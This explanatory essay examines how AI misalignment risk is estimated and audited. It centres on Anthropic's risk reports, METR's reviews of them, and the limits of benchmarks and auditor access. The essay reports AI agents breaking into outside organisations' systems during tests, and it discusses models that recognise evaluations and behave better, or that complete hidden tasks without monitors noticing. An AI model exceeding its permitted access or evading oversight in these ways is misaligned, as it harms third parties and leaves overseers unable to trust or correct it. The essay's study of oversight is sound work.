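Phrases like "very unlikely" can cover a wide range of probabilities. One reader might take the last row to mean a 1% chance that such misalignment exists, a 20% chance that the model would then attempt something catastrophic, and a 30% chance that safeguards would fail. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06%. Another reader might assume 5%, 50% and 40%, which gives a risk of 1%. Both could agree with Anthropic's wording, although the second reader's estimate is about 17 times higher.

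Anthropic had rated the risk "very low" in its previous report, in February. The company raised the rating to "low" in August but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

Much of the argument depends on the premise that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining the checks Anthropic uses to oversee them. If this is true, seeing no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, but if it is false, several of the other claims weaken at once. Suppose the premise has a 95% chance of being true, and the risk is 0.06% if it is true and 10% if it is false. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.06% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.56%, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the case in which the premise is false. A reviewer with limited time should therefore spend most of it checking this premise.

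### What METR saw and concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none to the review's conclusions.

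Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the internal one.

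The two halves of METR's verdict are compatible, because risk can be low despite weak safeguards as long as models aren't capable enough to defeat them. METR's tests show how hard it is to tell when models become that capable. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on how the results fitted the trend from earlier models and partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic. These tests measured research and programming rather than deception, so they support METR's October conclusion only indirectly.

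The conclusion also applies only to the models of 15 July. METR published its review three months later, and by then Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Opus 5.

### From a test result to a safety case

AI developers can make a safety case for a model, much as California requires for driverless cars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of argument that safety cases for advanced AI typically use. The developer can argue that the model lacks dangerous abilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Anthropic uses all three, but METR was persuaded mainly by the first.

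The table traces an invented example from a test to a claim about harm. In the example, testers ask a model to complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing, and the model fails all 300 times.

| Step in the argument | What supports it | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model never succeeded in the tests | Test records | Whether the monitor's verdicts were right |
| It would succeed in fewer than 1% of such tests | The rule of three | Whether the 300 tests were really independent |
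| It would rarely succeed in real work | Similarities between the tests and real work | Whether the model was trying, and whether real work offers easier chances |
| It could not seriously corrupt safety research | Knowledge of how staff check results | How many unnoticed actions would be enough |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | No past events | Whether there are other routes to catastrophe, and what counts as "low" |

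The evidence gets weaker with each step. An auditor could check the first two rows in a few days, but two experts could study the same material for months and still disagree about the last row. The safety case helps them identify the step they disagree about.

### No past events to count

Waymo's injury rate comes from about 182 crashes, and even its comparison of serious injuries rests on three. For AI catastrophes the count is zero, and the period without one is short. Suppose models of a certain ability have been in use for 12 months without a catastrophe. The highest monthly risk, p, that this record fails to rule out with 95% confidence is given by:

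(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.22

The record alone is therefore compatible with a 22% chance of catastrophe every month. Few people believe the risk is near that high, but they base that belief on other evidence. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a year without a catastrophe from older models may be weak evidence about the next year.

Smaller incidents provide some information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were mistakenly connected to the internet, so it is hard to tell how far they knowingly did something wrong.

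Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then found that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic also ran a wider scan of 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This is reassuring about the kind of incident Anthropic looked for. But dividing 4 by 481 million would not give a meaningful accident rate, because all four incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner and most of the other transcripts came from quite different work.

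No one knows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe. Unlike a driverless car company, which can eventually compare close passes with injuries, an AI developer has no catastrophes to compare its incidents with. A fall from four incidents to two could therefore mean that the risk has halved, or only that staff fixed one faulty test.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Because there are no recorded cases of the harm, developers test how models behave in made-up situations. These tests work badly if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

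Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerously misaligned. The tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, and a sound model always passes. After a pass, the suspicion falls to:

(0.10 × 0.10) ÷ (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 1.1%

If the tests expose a misaligned model only 20% of the time because it recognises most of them, a model that passes still has about an 8.2% chance of being misaligned. The test report would look the same whether or not the model had recognised most of the tests.

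This was also METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. In its August report, Anthropic argues that its assessment should work despite such awareness, but lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than it believes. The company could learn more by comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. But it would first have to find misbehaviour in ordinary use, which is difficult if the model hides it well.

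### Faults in the audit of a benchmark

A test can also fail to measure what it is named for, even if the model takes it at face value. Researchers often check a benchmark's construct validity by editing its questions. The score should stay the same when only the layout changes, but it should usually change when the substance of a question does. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports this kind of check on five safety benchmarks and two small open models, along with the errors in the study's own software.

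On two benchmarks, the software was supposed to change the labels on the answer options, but the scoring program used the original questions every time. An auditor who saw only the results might have concluded that changing the labels had little effect on the model's answers.

The software also failed to parse many answers. On one benchmark, it could parse only 44% of a model's replies and marked the rest wrong, so a model that answered 80% of the questions correctly would have scored about 35%. Li and colleagues introduced another bug while fixing an earlier one, and noticed it only because they looked at the raw output.

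A correct calculation can also mislead if it scores every benchmark the same way. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, tests for social bias by changing which group a question mentions, and a fair model should give much the same answer each time. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, an edit that reverses the truth should change the answer. A single formula that rewards changed answers would therefore lower a fair model's score on BBQ.

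None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six checks that Li and colleagues propose, but none could have, because two of the checks were not yet in place. The study shows that such faults occur in practice, but not how common they are. An auditor can guard against most of them with little effort by reading a few dozen raw questions and answers before trusting the totals.

### How much access is enough?

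An outside reviewer needs access to more than a summary to look for such faults. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

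Goyal and colleagues also measured how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internal workings, from asking it more questions, and from having more computing capacity for the analysis. They trained small programs to act as auditors and tested how well they did as each resource varied.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap in a model's decisions between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More questions and more computing capacity |
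| Detect a developer who passes off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to internal workings |
| Detect lies | Four language models | A first look at internal workings, after which more access added little |

New York's bias auditors could therefore gain more from better data than from seeing inside a hiring tool, but someone who suspects a developer of faking results needs to look inside. When the auditing programs had not been trained on a particular kind of lie, more access did not always help, although more computing capacity did. This matters for claims like Anthropic's because a reviewer is looking for misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. The experiments used much simpler systems than Mythos 5, so Goyal and colleagues offer a method for finding out what auditors need rather than a rule for how much access to give them.

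METR could not query a model for its October misalignment review, but its access has since improved. In October Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The first results appeared in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have a better-informed judgement than they had from the October review, but less of the evidence they would need to check it.

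Better access does not make a reviewer independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR itself disclosed the ties and said that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded reviewers to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is weak on independence, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Despite these ties, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic several times.

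Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal arrangement in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. They want outside auditors to have deep and secure access to confidential information, so that they can verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against relevant standards. They define four assurance levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With such a scale, readers could see at a glance that a review of one internal document provides much less assurance than months of work inside the company, though the scale would not define how much risk is acceptable.

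### What the law requires

The law doesn't settle that question either. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them and manage their risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. According to Stelling and colleagues, it is unclear what counts as a violation.

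Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so METR had no legal threshold to apply to Anthropic's claim. Li and colleagues add that the AI Act, like the voluntary American guidance and the Chinese national standard they examined, doesn't require any particular academic benchmark. SB 53's duty to report incidents covers only "critical safety incidents", which the law defines in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face breach did not trigger it. Some bills in Congress would require audits of leading developers, but none had become law as of late November 2026.

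Both laws therefore give a lot of weight to what companies write in their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If a framework doesn't state what risk the company accepts, a reader can't tell what its safeguards are meant to achieve.

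Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, not what staff do, so the low scores don't prove that the companies are careless. The criteria also come from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. But a company that adopted its peers' best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could avoid much of the vagueness. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score may have changed.

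### Judgement without a threshold

Some people think a numerical threshold would be premature. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that researchers haven't yet settled on ways to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims are too imprecise to "verify" or "disprove", so outside reviewers should behave like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can so that others can reach their own conclusions. On this view, a company that had to name a number today would probably choose something easy to measure, and the public might mistake it for a measure of catastrophic risk.

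METR's reviews show that a qualified judgement can be useful without a number. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report had not adequately supported its claim of "very low" risk from automated research. The October review publicly reported that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker from the inside than from the outside. Each finding gave the company something to fix and outsiders a reason to trust its next report slightly less.

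The opposing view is that a claim of "low" risk cannot be proved wrong. A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with a risk of 0.06%, 1% or even 10%. If a catastrophe did happen, Anthropic could still say that the risk had been low and the world unlucky. Facebook's managers could at least have failed the criteria they wrote for themselves, because an assessor could have found that a control had not worked.

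A threshold can help even when nobody is certain whether it has been crossed. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. But because Anthropic had a threshold, METR could disagree with it about something more specific than whether the risk was low.

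Anthropic could do the same for misalignment by attaching thresholds to its premises instead of to catastrophe. For example, it could promise that its models will not complete a hidden task unnoticed in any of 300 new tests that outsiders design and run, and that it will withdraw the "low" rating if one does. The number 300 is arbitrary, and passing every test would still leave the lower rows of the safety-case table to judgement. Because METR's agreement depends mainly on what the July models could not do, the promise should also lapse whenever Anthropic starts using a more capable model, until outsiders have repeated the tests.
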